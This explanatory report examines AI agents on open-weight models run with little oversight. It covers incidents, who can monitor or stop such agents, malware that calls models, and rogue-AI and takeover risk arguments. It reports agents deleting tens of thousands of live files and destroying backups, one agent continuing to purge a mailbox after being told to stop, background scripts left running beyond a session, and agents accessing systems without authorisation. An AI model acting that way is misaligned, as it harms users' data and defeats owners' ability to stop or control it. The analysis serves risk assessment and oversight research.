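TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a similar case from September 2026 in more detail. A developer asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing stock options, working on copies and leaving the original files alone. Ten of the eleven repairs went well. The last involved clearing out a test environment with 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to another place on the disk, in this case the original files. The agent followed them and deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes, including 48,218 live ones. It also destroyed the stored history that might have allowed the files to be restored.

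The agent reported the damage itself, but only after it was done, with the message "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something." An approval prompt might not have prevented it, since the user would have seen a command to clean up a test folder, which was part of the job. Many Reddit users pointed out that a copy of the files on another machine would have helped. This account comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it is less certain than its level of detail makes it seem.

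In another accident, Claude deleted 700 GB from a developer's home directory during a test of deletion safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware (*Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*). An unsupervised agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*).

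For mistakes like these, limits set in advance matter more than supervision, because nobody reviews a command during a nine-second accident. One such limit is denying the agent permission to delete the database.

### Did any agent keep going after its owner wanted it stopped?

Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, connected OpenClaw to her Gmail account in late February 2026. She had first tried the agent on a test mailbox, where it worked properly, according to 24tv.ua's Russian-language news report *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*. On her main account, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and kept going while she ordered it to stop. Yue wrote on X that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. 24tv.ua doesn't name the model.

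A "stop" sent through a chat app is just more text to the model, which may receive it late or give it too little weight, so the incident doesn't show that the agent resisted being switched off. Ending the program stops the loop regardless of what the model outputs. Anyone who leaves an agent alone with their mail therefore needs a way to end the program remotely.

But ending the loop may not be enough. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked Ash to watch a file. Ash started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete. Scripts like these are ordinary software, so they keep running on the machine even if the owner closes the account that supplies the model.

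Ash and Flux also exchanged messages for at least nine days after a researcher told each to answer the other. They used about 60,000 tokens and, without being asked, designed a protocol for coordinating agents. The owner intervened after more than a week. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, 60,000 tokens cost less than four cents. The true total was probably higher because earlier messages were sent to the model again with each new one, but a loop like this could easily go unnoticed on a monthly bill.

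The opposite mistake had happened earlier, when the owners thought Flux was stuck in an endless loop with another agent and took it down in a panic. In fact, a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

MJ Rathbun's owner could have shut the agent down on the first day but chose not to. No agent in these cases prevented its owner from ending the program.

### Why so few accidents are traced to open models

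| Case | Model | When someone noticed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun's attack | Several, none named | The same day | The account went inactive after the target asked the owner to shut it down |
| Ash and Flux's exchange | Kimi K2.5, open-weight | Unclear | The owner, after more than a week |
| Yue's mailbox | Not named | While it was happening | Yue, at the computer |
| The wiped database | Unclear | Unclear | It was over in nine seconds |
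| The developer's 48,218 files | Claude, closed | When the agent reported it | It was over in under two minutes |

The only confirmed open-weight model in the table comes from a study. There were more accidents in autumn 2026, but apparently nobody has traced any of them to a user's own agent running on an open-weight model. Such accidents could be rare, or they could happen without anyone identifying the model or reporting them.

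The least convincing explanation is that these accidents are rare. Open models handle most of the traffic that OpenClaw sends through OpenRouter, and nothing in the tests suggests they make fewer mistakes than Claude. Wang and colleagues cite over 220,000 deployed OpenClaw instances. If only one in a thousand destroyed something valuable in a year, whatever model it ran, there would be 220 accidents, and news outlets have covered only a handful.

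Open-model agents could still do less damage on average. Asplund notes that developers mostly switch to open models for easier tasks, and the missing files that Wang and Huang found with small local models are easier to fix than a missing database.

Reporters often name the scaffold instead of the model, because the scaffold is the product the user installed. This makes the model hard to identify. Mallett's article describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic, but Cursor is another company's product and can run models from several developers. The mistake may mean that the agent was using Claude, but it isn't proof.

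The owner may not know which model was responsible either. An OpenClaw user can set Claude as the main model and a small local Qwen model as the fallback, so an agent may switch from a closed model to an open one overnight because a server is down. Hosted services can also switch models. Before the deletion of the 700 GB home directory, Anthropic's safety system had moved the session to Claude Opus 4.8, and that switch may have contributed to the deletion.

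Outsiders can seldom tell from an agent's actions which model it ran on. The format of an error message suggested that Lobstar Wilde ran on Claude, but most agents leave no such clue in public, and the style of their posts depends heavily on the character the owner wrote. Jin and colleagues list traceability among the unsolved problems with OpenClaw. The scaffold has to specify which model to call, so the owner's machine usually has a record. Hosting companies have records too, though in MJ Rathbun's case no single company would have all of them.

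Many accidents probably go unreported. The developer who lost 48,218 files received more than 1,400 replies in five days, and the prevailing opinion was that only he was to blame. Few people would report an accident if they expected that response. The cases that become public tend to involve a well-known product or an unusual victim, such as a safety researcher whose own agent ignored her. Reporters would probably not cover a hobbyist whose Qwen agent deleted a folder of holiday photos.

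Unlike the developer of a downloaded model, closed-model developers can also find accidents that nobody has complained about. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all acknowledged in 2026 that their models had accessed real computer systems without authorisation during tests, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. The companies were running these agents themselves, so the incidents aren't evidence of how users behave. But OpenAI was able to review what its agents had done, and by late September it had notified more than 100 organisations that they might have been affected. It has also set up a system for disclosing such incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*.

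The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that agents on open models are safe. It would be stronger evidence if owners routinely named the model when they reported an accident.

### Malware that calls open models

Open models are easier to identify in malware, because a program that calls a model has to specify which one. Such malware contains the attacker's prompts, sends them to a language model and runs the commands that come back. Parts of its code can therefore differ between attacks, which makes it harder for antivirus software to recognise.

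In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported a real attack in which malware used a Qwen coding model to generate commands for collecting documents and information from infected computers. CERT-UA linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments connect with Russian military intelligence. The malware reached the model through hosted inference on Hugging Face, which could have cut off the attackers' access.

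Another example was a research prototype from New York University, with no known victims. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware that generated its code with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, run through Ollama. The university's researchers then explained that it was their experiment. It showed that a downloadable model could generate ransomware code without a hosting company.

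Both programs differ from the accidents above because the operators of this kind of malware want it to act without approval prompts. The person who needs protection is the owner of the infected computer, who doesn't know that an AI model is involved.

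## Who besides the user can see or stop an agent on an open model?

A company that hosts the model receives everything the agent sends to the model and can stop serving the agent. If the model runs on the user's own machine, its developer can't see the agent or switch it off, and most other parties can only block what the agent tries to reach. There seems to be no public case of a host cutting off an ordinary user's agent because nobody was supervising it.

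| Party | If a company hosts the open model | If the user hosts it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sees nothing, unless it is also the host | Sees nothing |
| Inference host | Processes every request and can refuse service | Not involved |
| Router, if the user has one | Records each request and can close the account | Not involved |
| Cloud company, if the user rents a server | Can shut down the scaffold | Can shut down the scaffold and the model |
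| Home internet provider | Can cut the connection, which stops the agent | Can cut the connection, but the agent can still act on the machine |
| Services where the agent has accounts | See what it does there and can suspend the account | The same |

### The model's developer

The developer of a closed model can withdraw it from all users at once. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released only days earlier. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, reported that the company was disabling both for all customers. Fable 5 was widely available again by 30 June, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), but Mythos 5 returned only for government-approved US organisations.

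Any agent running on either model lost access to it, whatever settings its owner had chosen. A government could order hosts to stop serving an open model such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but the order wouldn't affect copies people had already downloaded.

Developers can also set rules for using their models. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes policies that list prohibited content and areas of use, and notes that companies enforce such policies unevenly across digital technologies in general. When a model is downloaded, its developer must also find out that someone is using it before enforcing a policy.

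Developers have more influence over hosts, which are identifiable businesses. Tunguz, an investor, reports in the blog post *The Great Segmentation* that Z.AI released GLM-5.3-Flash under the permissive MIT licence in August 2026, and two days later made its flagship model subject to a review that apparently applies to hosts with $10 billion in revenue. A condition like that might keep a model off a large cloud service, but it wouldn't affect someone running the model privately.

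### The inference host

A host receives far more information about an agent than the developer of a downloaded model does. Each request contains the whole conversation so far, which for the mailbox agent includes the text of the emails it has read. A host that stored and read these requests could know more about the agent's work than an owner who never opens the log.

The host can't tell whether anyone is supervising the agent. The scaffold handles approval prompts on the user's side, and once a tool has run, the next request looks much the same whether a person approved the action or nobody saw it. A long gap before the result might mean that a person was deciding or that the command was slow.

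Hosts differ in what they keep. OpenRouter sorts the hosts it works with into three groups:

- hosts with zero retention, which don't routinely store prompts or replies after processing them;
- hosts with "Safety Retention", which may keep prompts and replies from any request, but only to prevent abuse;
- other hosts, which keep data for a stated period and in some cases may train models on it.

OpenRouter's *Zero Data Retention* describes a setting that lets users send requests only to hosts that store nothing. The setting protects people with confidential work, but anyone planning to misuse an agent can turn it on too.

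Individual hosts offer similar choices. Doubleword stores customers' content by default, according to its *Data Usage Policy*, but customers can sign a separate agreement or turn on zero retention for some of its services. Even then, Doubleword may keep operational metadata for purposes such as billing and preventing abuse.

A host or router can still check requests without storing them. OpenRouter does this for child sexual abuse material, even in zero-retention traffic, and may keep flagged content for human review and reporting. Its data-handling overview describes no other content screening. Hosts in the "Safety Retention" group presumably look for other kinds of misuse, but the label doesn't show what they look for or how often they act on it.

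Developers of closed models are building closer monitoring into their strongest products. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic keeps data for 30 days when business customers use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. OpenAI is testing a system that looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends the company a narrow safety signal but not the text. Checking related interactions together is useful for agents because a harmful task may consist of many steps that each look harmless.

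Hosts of open models could use the same methods, but they have less power to insist on them. A customer who dislikes one host's monitoring of DeepSeek can often buy access to the same weights from another host, whereas only Anthropic and the companies it licenses can offer Claude.

### The router

OpenRouter doesn't store prompts or replies by default, but it keeps a record of each request. The data that Aubakirova and colleagues analysed included the model, the number of tokens, whether the request was cancelled and where the account was billed. Users can't have OpenRouter delete these activity logs. Without reading any prompts or replies, the company could therefore identify an account that makes tool calls every few seconds for days.

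OpenRouter can log users' full prompts and replies, but this is off by default. In an organisation, administrators can view everything that members log, so an employer can use these logs to review an agent on a hosted open model in detail.

OpenRouter can also suspend or close an account at its discretion, according to ConductAtlas' *Account Termination and Service Suspension*, a third-party summary of its terms. In a later record of changes to those terms, ConductAtlas adds that OpenRouter may scan uploaded files for malware without notice, suspend access, and report files to the police where the law requires it.

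There seems to be no public record of OpenRouter using these powers against an agent. Closing an account might not stop an agent for long, because the owner can enter a key for another service, and a scaffold with a fallback model may switch automatically. MJ Rathbun's owner was already using several providers.

### Cloud and internet providers

If the agent runs on a rented server, the cloud company can shut down the whole machine. Unlike cutting off the model, this also stops any background scripts the agent has left running. SentinelLABS notes that cloud companies can also revoke credentials or block a machine's network traffic. It says these controls often don't exist for home networks and cheap rented servers, where a security team may find a problem but have no contractual or legal authority to fix it.

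A home internet provider can usually see which servers a customer's computer contacts, but most of the traffic is encrypted. To the provider, a local agent reading email looks much like an ordinary mail program. The provider could cut the connection, but that would also cut off everyone else in the home, and an agent with a local model could still edit or delete files.

It can also be hard to find out who is responsible for a machine. SentinelLABS sorted public Ollama servers by type of network using two methods, which left 16% and 19% of them unlabeled. If these shares apply to all 175,108 hosts in the scans, about 28,000 to 33,000 were unlabeled.

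SentinelLABS describes nearly a fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous because its network type is missing, but the owners may still be traceable. Each internet address belongs to a network, whose operator may be able to look up the customer. Knowing the network type doesn't identify the owner either. A server marked "telecom" could belong to any of a company's millions of customers, and normally only the company can tell which. The 16–19% therefore shows how often the classification failed, and the share of owners whom an outsider couldn't identify is probably much higher. The scans can't find servers closed to the internet, so outsiders don't have an address for those.

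### Services where the agent has accounts

GitHub, Gmail or X can suspend an agent's account no matter where its model runs. These services also see the actions that affect other people, such as publishing a post or sending a message, which a model host sees only as requests and results. Someone running a model at home can avoid hosts and routers, but an agent that deals with the outside world still needs accounts.

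The services have trouble recognising agents, though. An agent that uses its owner's Gmail account looks like the owner, and suspending the account would lock the owner out too. Agents with their own accounts are easier to block. The agent MJ Rathbun had its own GitHub account, but the reports of that case don't mention GitHub suspending it. The people who run a project or forum may react faster than the company that hosts it, as Shambaugh did when he rejected the agent's code.

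Agents that pay in ether from their own wallets avoid even this check on their payments, because there is no bank account to freeze.

### What happened when Anthropic restricted OpenClaw

Anthropic's restriction of OpenClaw is the best available test of what users do when a company makes its model harder to use in agents. From 4 April 2026, Claude subscribers could no longer run OpenClaw on their flat-rate plans. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited limited capacity, not safety, and planned to extend the rule to other outside agent tools.

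Users could keep using Claude in OpenClaw if they paid by use, so this was a price rise, not a ban. Some reported costs 10 to 50 times higher than before. Anthropic offered a one-time credit worth a month's subscription. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, accused Anthropic of copying features from open-source tools and then locking those tools out.

The restriction didn't last. In mid-May Anthropic announced a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200 for outside agents, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026). The credit was due to start on 15 June, but Anthropic paused the plan that day. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* confirmed that third-party apps still drew on ordinary subscription limits. OpenClaw's documentation reports that Anthropic's staff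 have allowed this kind of use again.

In the meantime, switching an OpenClaw agent from Claude to an open model was easy. Hugging Face had published its guide a week before the restriction took effect. The guide recommended GLM-5 for people who wanted a hosted model and suggested asking a coding agent, such as Claude Code, to make the change.

In *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*, an analyst at the research firm Forrester describes making such a switch. Keeping Claude in the analyst's OpenClaw assistant would have cost $25 to $50 a day. The analyst first looked into running a model at home, but the gaming PC had only a 24 GB graphics card, and a Mac with 256 GB of memory had a waiting time of about five months. The analyst then used OpenRouter to redirect the assistant's requests to Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model, which cut the cost about twentyfold, but kept a Claude subscription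 for serious coding.

Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) mentions people exploring local models to avoid usage limits. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported in May that OpenAI had tried to attract Claude's heavy users to its own coding agent, so some of those who left Claude may have switched to another closed model.

Nobody seems to have counted how many Claude subscribers moved to each alternative after Anthropic's restriction. OpenRouter's rankings can't be used to work this out, because those subscribers had connected directly to Anthropic. If one of them moved to Kimi through OpenRouter, the traffic would look the same as a new OpenClaw user's. Open models also led OpenClaw's ranking on OpenRouter in March, before the restriction, so their later growth can't simply be attributed to it.

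The episode shows that refusing or repricing a model is a weak way to stop an agent in an open scaffold. The owner can usually keep the agent's files, accounts and permissions and change only the model. Anthropic can then no longer see the agent. In the Forrester case, OpenRouter and a host took Anthropic's place, so companies could still cut off the agent's model. If the analyst's hardware had been good enough to run the model, no company could have done that.

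### China's restrictions on OpenClaw

In March 2026 Chinese authorities told government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, not to install OpenClaw on office devices, according to unnamed sources cited in The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). The Indian Express' *China warns state agencies, banks against installing apps running OpenClaw* adds that many organisations had to report existing installations for security checks and possible removal. Some employees also couldn't use it on personal phones connected to a company network, and the ban reportedly extended to relatives of military personnel. Some notices only required prior approval.

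China's cybersecurity centre, CNCERT/CC, also publicly advised state bodies and banks against installing OpenClaw on work devices, according to heise online's *AI bot hype in China*. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the industry ministry published security guidelines for users through its vulnerability database and that the central bank separately warned about AI in finance.

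These measures target the scaffold, so they apply whether the agent uses an open model or a closed one. They also rely on the employer, who can inspect an office computer and remove software from it even if the model runs entirely on that machine. The employer cannot do this on an employee's home computer.

Other parts of the state were encouraging people to use OpenClaw at the same time. Fortune (2026) reports that local governments offered grants to startups building on it, and that nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have it installed on their laptops.

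The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026) reports that people began selling uninstallation services on Chinese resale sites, which is the clearest sign that the warnings had any effect. Some customers may have been complying with the notices, and others may have worried about security or grown tired of the program. None of these reports gives figures for how many office computers had OpenClaw or how many had it removed.

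## Is low-oversight deployment of any capable open model close to certain?

If an open-weight model is popular for agents, somebody is almost certainly running it with high autonomy and little oversight. This is less certain for capable open models in general, because some have hardly any users. Whether such use causes serious harm also depends on what the agent can do, how long it runs and whether anyone steps in.

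People who call such deployments inevitable could mean any of four things:

- At least one person will run the model this way.
- Many people will.
- People will do it with the most capable open models, and not only with small or outdated ones.
- Some of these agents will have enough access, for long enough, to matter to people other than their owners.

### The many-actors argument

The usual argument for at least one such user is that a large enough crowd will include somebody who does almost anything. Suppose N people could run a model unsupervised, and each does so with probability p, independently of the others. Each person refrains with probability 1 − p, so all of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one person does it is therefore:

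1 − (1 − p)^N

For N, take the 216,000 or so downloads of the abliterated Qwen3.5-27B, and pretend for now that each download is a different person.

| p, the chance that a given person does it | Expected number of people who do it | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 21.6 | More than 99.9999% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.16 | 88% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.216 | 19% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.0216 | 2% |

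The chance that at least one person does it depends almost entirely on N times p, the expected number of people who do. If that number is three or more, the chance is above 95%. If it is far below one, the chance roughly equals that number, so doubling the number of people doubles the chance. A large population alone therefore doesn't make it nearly certain. With 216,000 people, p has to be at least about 1 in 72,000 for the chance to reach 95%.

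The size of p depends on what the person has to want. Very few people would give an agent a murderous goal and mean it. Leaving an agent to sort files overnight takes no bad intentions, and OpenClaw users can do it without making any decision about oversight, because the program runs shell commands without approval by default. Nobody has measured p among people who already use a model in such an agent, but 1 in 10 is a more plausible guess than 1 in 10,000. If p is 1 in 10, 29 agent users are enough to raise the chance of at least one unsupervised deployment above 95%.

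### Where the formula misleads

Download counts can overstate the number of users because one person may download a model several times. If the average person downloaded the Qwen model ten times, N is 21,600, and with p at 1 in 100,000 the chance falls from 88% to 19%. Many of those people will also never have connected the model to an agent. For models that companies host, downloads undercount users, because someone can run an agent on DeepSeek for a year without downloading anything.

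A more serious problem is that people's choices aren't independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a fault in a model's published files prevents anyone from running it as an agent. The chance of at least one deployment is then 0.5 × [1 − (1 − p)^N], which can't exceed 50% however large N is. Such faults do occur. The abliterated Gemma that Fafuła tested came with a template that garbled its instructions, and everyone who used that copy unchanged would have had the same trouble.

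This ceiling is often temporary, since somebody may repair the template and publish a new copy. It also disappears once people can see that a model works in agents, as trillions of tokens of traffic have shown for the models at the top of OpenClaw's ranking.

Uncertainty about p works the same way. Suppose we think p is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. The formula gives near certainty for the first value and 19% for the second, so the right answer is their average, 60%. Averaging p first, to about 1 in 20,000, and putting that into the formula gives 99.998%, which is far too high. If people are more careful than we think, p is lower for all of them at once, so having more people doesn't average out the error.

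Differences between individuals have the opposite effect. For the same average p, they make at least one unsupervised deployment more likely than the formula suggests. If one of the 216,000 were certain to run the model unsupervised and everyone else were certain not to, the average p would be 1 in 216,000. The formula would give a 63% chance, although the true chance would be 100%. Real users vary a lot, from people who approve every command to the owner of Lobstar Wilde, who gave an agent $50,000 out of boredom.

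Default settings also make users' choices correlated. If OpenClaw's developers made approval prompts the default again, p would fall for thousands of people on the same day. That could greatly reduce the number of unsupervised agents, but it would hardly affect the chance of there being at least one, because some users would turn the prompts off.

### How many people, and how much access?

*Agents of Chaos* documents a low-oversight deployment of one open-weight model, Kimi K2.5. Two agents running on the model had unrestricted shell access and exchanged messages for at least nine days before their owner intervened. The agents belonged to researchers who wanted to see what would go wrong, so the case doesn't show how ordinary users behave, but it still counts as a low-oversight deployment of that model.

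The evidence that people run popular models such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with little oversight is indirect. People send these models enormous numbers of tokens from OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. OpenClaw doesn't ask for approval by default, and both programs can run scheduled jobs while their users sleep. It is extremely unlikely that every user has turned on approval prompts or watched every run. A probability above 99% seems justified, even without a published log of a single case.

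A rough calculation supports the stronger claim that many people do this. Wang and colleagues cite over 220,000 deployed OpenClaw instances. If a quarter of them use an open model, and one in ten of those sometimes works unattended with real access, there are about 5,500 such agents. If the fractions are instead 5% and one in a hundred, there are about 110. These fractions are guesses, and some instances may be idle. But the low guesses are very low, given how much of OpenClaw's traffic on OpenRouter goes to open models, and they leave out Hermes Agent. There are very likely hundreds of such agents, and more likely than not thousands.

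Estimating how many of them have enough access and time to matter to other people is much harder. The agent MJ Rathbun needed little more than a blog and a GitHub account to attack a volunteer programmer's reputation. An agent on an open model with the same accounts and instructions could very probably do the same. Somebody has very likely given one that much access, since it takes only a free account and a few lines of instructions.

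If "to matter" means harm to thousands of people, there is almost no evidence. None of the known accidents with users' own agents, running on any model, came near that scale. To cause that much harm, an agent would need access that few private users can give, such as control of a widely used service, or the ability to obtain such access itself.

### Does it hold for "any capable model"?

The cost of running the largest open models deters careless users only if they run the models at home. Through a host, an agent can call DeepSeek V4.1 Flash nonstop for $17 to $33 a day. The models that lead OpenClaw's ranking are also recent and large, so people aren't saving the strongest open models for supervised work. Top open models still rarely run unattended on hardware that no company controls.

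The strongest closed models are still ahead of the open ones. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average on ClawGym's tests, and Hermes Agent's users kept paying for Claude while they moved routine work elsewhere. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives one reason a gap might persist, which is that developers of open models generally don't receive the feedback and usage logs that closed developers use to improve their products.

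This gap has little effect on the claim about deployment, because many open models can already carry a task through many rounds of tool calls. The gap matters more for harm. If a dangerous ability appears in closed models first, people have some time to prepare before anyone can download a model with it.

But a lag only postpones the problem. Users can also improve an open model after its release with further training or a better scaffold, so a test on release day may underestimate what the same weights can do a year later, when the developer can no longer withdraw them.

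The claim that "any" capable open model will be deployed this way is harder to support for unpopular models. OpenRouter has recorded OpenClaw using 504 models, but three of them account for 70% of the tokens in its top ten. If the 10.5 trillion total covers a month, as it seems to, the models outside the top ten shared about 2 trillion tokens. About 960 agents would use that many if each made an 8,000-token call every ten seconds around the clock. That averages roughly two agents for each of the other 494 models, though the real distribution is surely uneven, with hundreds of agents on some models and only a brief trial on others.

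The many-actors argument is weak when a model has so few users. If a model has three agent users and p is 1 in 10, the chance that at least one leaves it unsupervised is 27%. Some of these models have more users elsewhere, and many of the least-used ones are old versions or too weak to count as capable. But a developer could easily publish a capable model that hardly anyone uses, perhaps because a cheaper one comes out the next week.

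Low-oversight deployment is close to certain for any capable open model with at least a few dozen agent users. Many models have fewer, but they account for very little use.

### Why some researchers think one person is enough

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside argue in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that when many people have access to a powerful technology, "it only takes one individual" to cause great damage. They say recklessness could be just as dangerous as malice. They treat the risk of an engineered pandemic as proportional to the number of people with the skills and equipment to make a pathogen. The many-actors formula gives the same relationship when N times p is small.

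*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* cites ChaosGPT as an example of somebody deliberately creating a rogue agent. The paper calls it "merely a warning" because it couldn't make long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. ChaosGPT ran on a closed model, so the example supports the paper's point that some people want to create rogue agents but doesn't show what difference open weights make.

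Hendrycks and colleagues also list people who might want to release a more capable agent of this kind:

- accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible and oppose restrictions on it;
- people who have lost their livelihoods to automation and want revenge;
- people who have grown attached to a chatbot and think it deserves rights or autonomy;
- sociopaths and psychopaths, whom they put at around 3% of the population.

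The last figure, the only number in the list, can't be used as p. If 3% of people would release a destructive agent, a group of 100 people would have a 95% chance of including at least one who would. Almost nobody with such a personality tries to kill large numbers of strangers, so the true p must be far smaller. The list makes it plausible that p isn't zero, which may be enough for the argument if N is large enough.

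Bengio argues similarly in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that if the recipe for a rogue AI becomes public, "one or a few genocidal humans" would be enough to build one. He acknowledges that few people want to do this and that they have mostly lacked the means so far. A public recipe would give them the means, even if they remained rare.

Bengio also accepts the objection that people won't necessarily build everything they could, but replies that there are several routes to a rogue AI and some involve no bad intentions. A company or an army might give a system more autonomy to gain an advantage over its rivals, and the system might then pursue its goal in a way nobody intended. He wrote this when AutoGPT was new, and he was clear that no existing system was dangerous enough. He also expected that any hacker would be able to add their own instructions to a downloadable model, which is now a routine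 part of setting up OpenClaw.

Hendrycks and Bengio worry about people releasing a very powerful AI with a destructive goal, or with goals that its makers have failed to control. This is much rarer than leaving an agent alone with a mailbox. Someone may well do it if such a model becomes available, but the near certainty of unsupervised mailbox agents is no evidence that they will. The two acts have different values of p, and for releasing such an AI we can't say whether p is closer to one in a million or one in a billion.

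### The unilateralist's curse

A well-meaning group can also cause harm when any one member can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they became one of the country's worst pests.

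In their model, N people each consider the same project, whose true value to the world is V. Each wants to go ahead only if V is positive, but sees only V plus a random error. If V is negative, p is the chance that a given person's error is large enough to make the project look good. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is again 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and V is −1, the project is clearly bad, but each person has a 16% chance of judging it good. The chance that at least one person acts is about 50% with four people, 58% with five and 97% with twenty. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The person who makes the most optimistic mistake determines whether the project goes ahead, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimates the prize.

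This model fits the developers of AI models better than their users. A developer who publishes weights makes them available to everyone, and nobody can take the release back. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI favour keeping frontier models closed, while NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face favour open ones. If five developers can each train a model with some dangerous ability, the public may still get it from one of them even if the other four withhold it.

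Someone who leaves an agent running overnight is mostly thinking about their own convenience, not about whether the world would be better off. Their run is also separate from everyone else's, so one person's mistake doesn't decide the outcome for everyone, as Austin's did. The comparison with the rabbits would hold if an agent could copy itself to other machines and keep running there.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in such a situation should hold back more than their own judgement suggests. In one version of the model, two people should each act only if they estimate the project's value at more than 0.54 times the typical error in such estimates. For four people, the threshold rises to 1 times the typical error. They could also take a vote or follow existing laws and customs. A handful of AI developers might manage this, but thousands of agent users who don't know each other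 can't take a vote, and few of them would think they had a shared decision to make.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that not all agents are subject to the curse. People who take their own fallibility into account act more cautiously, so p is lower among them. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational people could avoid the curse even without communicating. But the argument for at least one deployment depends on the least careful member of the crowd, and a few people who have never heard of the curse would be enough to bring it back.

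*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects instead that history doesn't support the case against acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. This is a good reason not to treat every lone decision as a mistake, but it doesn't show that such decisions are unlikely. If anything, it suggests that people will keep making them.

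### Does an open model add to the risk?

Kapoor and colleagues don't dispute that people will use open models in ways nobody can monitor. They ask about the marginal risk, meaning how much risk this adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and older software.

Their framework for answering it has six steps:

1. Name the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
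3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, and found six incomplete. They stress that an incomplete study may still be right, but it doesn't by itself show that open models increase risk.

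The marginal risk of open models can differ a lot between threats. Kapoor and colleagues judged it low for software that finds security holes automatically, because attackers had long had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Open image models ran on ordinary devices and made such images much easier to create for people with no technical skill, and their use had already harmed people.

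Their low rating for security holes dates from February 2024 and rested on the stated assumption that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Models have improved enormously since then, so anyone citing the rating today would have to repeat the analysis.

The same steps are useful for accidents involving unattended agents, though Kapoor and colleagues designed them for deliberate misuse. Without open models, many users would run the same agents on closed ones. The agent that deleted 48,218 live files, for example, used Claude, a closed model. Using an open model instead of a closed one therefore probably adds little risk of everyday accidents per hour of running.

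Open models do increase the hours that agents run, because they are so cheap that people have less reason to switch an agent off. They also add some agents that no company can stop, because those agents run on the user's own hardware. So far these agents mostly use small models, which limits the damage they can do but also makes them more likely to fail. The marginal risk will grow if home machines can run much stronger models.

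In their paper on marginal risk, Kapoor and colleagues mention AI takeover scenarios only in a footnote, to say that they don't consider them. Since these are what Hendrycks and Bengio fear most, the two sides disagree less than they appear to. Someone can consistently believe that open models have added little to the risk of phishing and that a far more capable open model could be disastrous. Bengio, Kapoor and Kapoor's co-author Narayanan are all in the author list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

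Official advice has also moved towards monitoring and defence. According to *MAIAM*, a US government report concluded in 2024 that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act as they improved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that prevention alone isn't enough once weights are public and calls for tools to trace harmful models and their actions to their origin. Such tools would have helped in the case of MJ Rathbun, where no outsider could tell which model was responsible.

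### From deployment to harm

The probability that someone will deploy a capable open model with little oversight is only one term in an estimate of catastrophic risk. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio presents such an estimate as a poll in which people assign probabilities to four statements. He assumes throughout that society makes no relevant changes to its rules.

- A: within ten years, we will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford.
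- B: if so, someone will intentionally give it a goal that would be catastrophic if achieved.
- C: if A is true, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong drive to preserve itself.
- D: even then, existing defences will protect us.

The probability of catastrophe is then approximately:

PA × [1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)] × (1 − PD)

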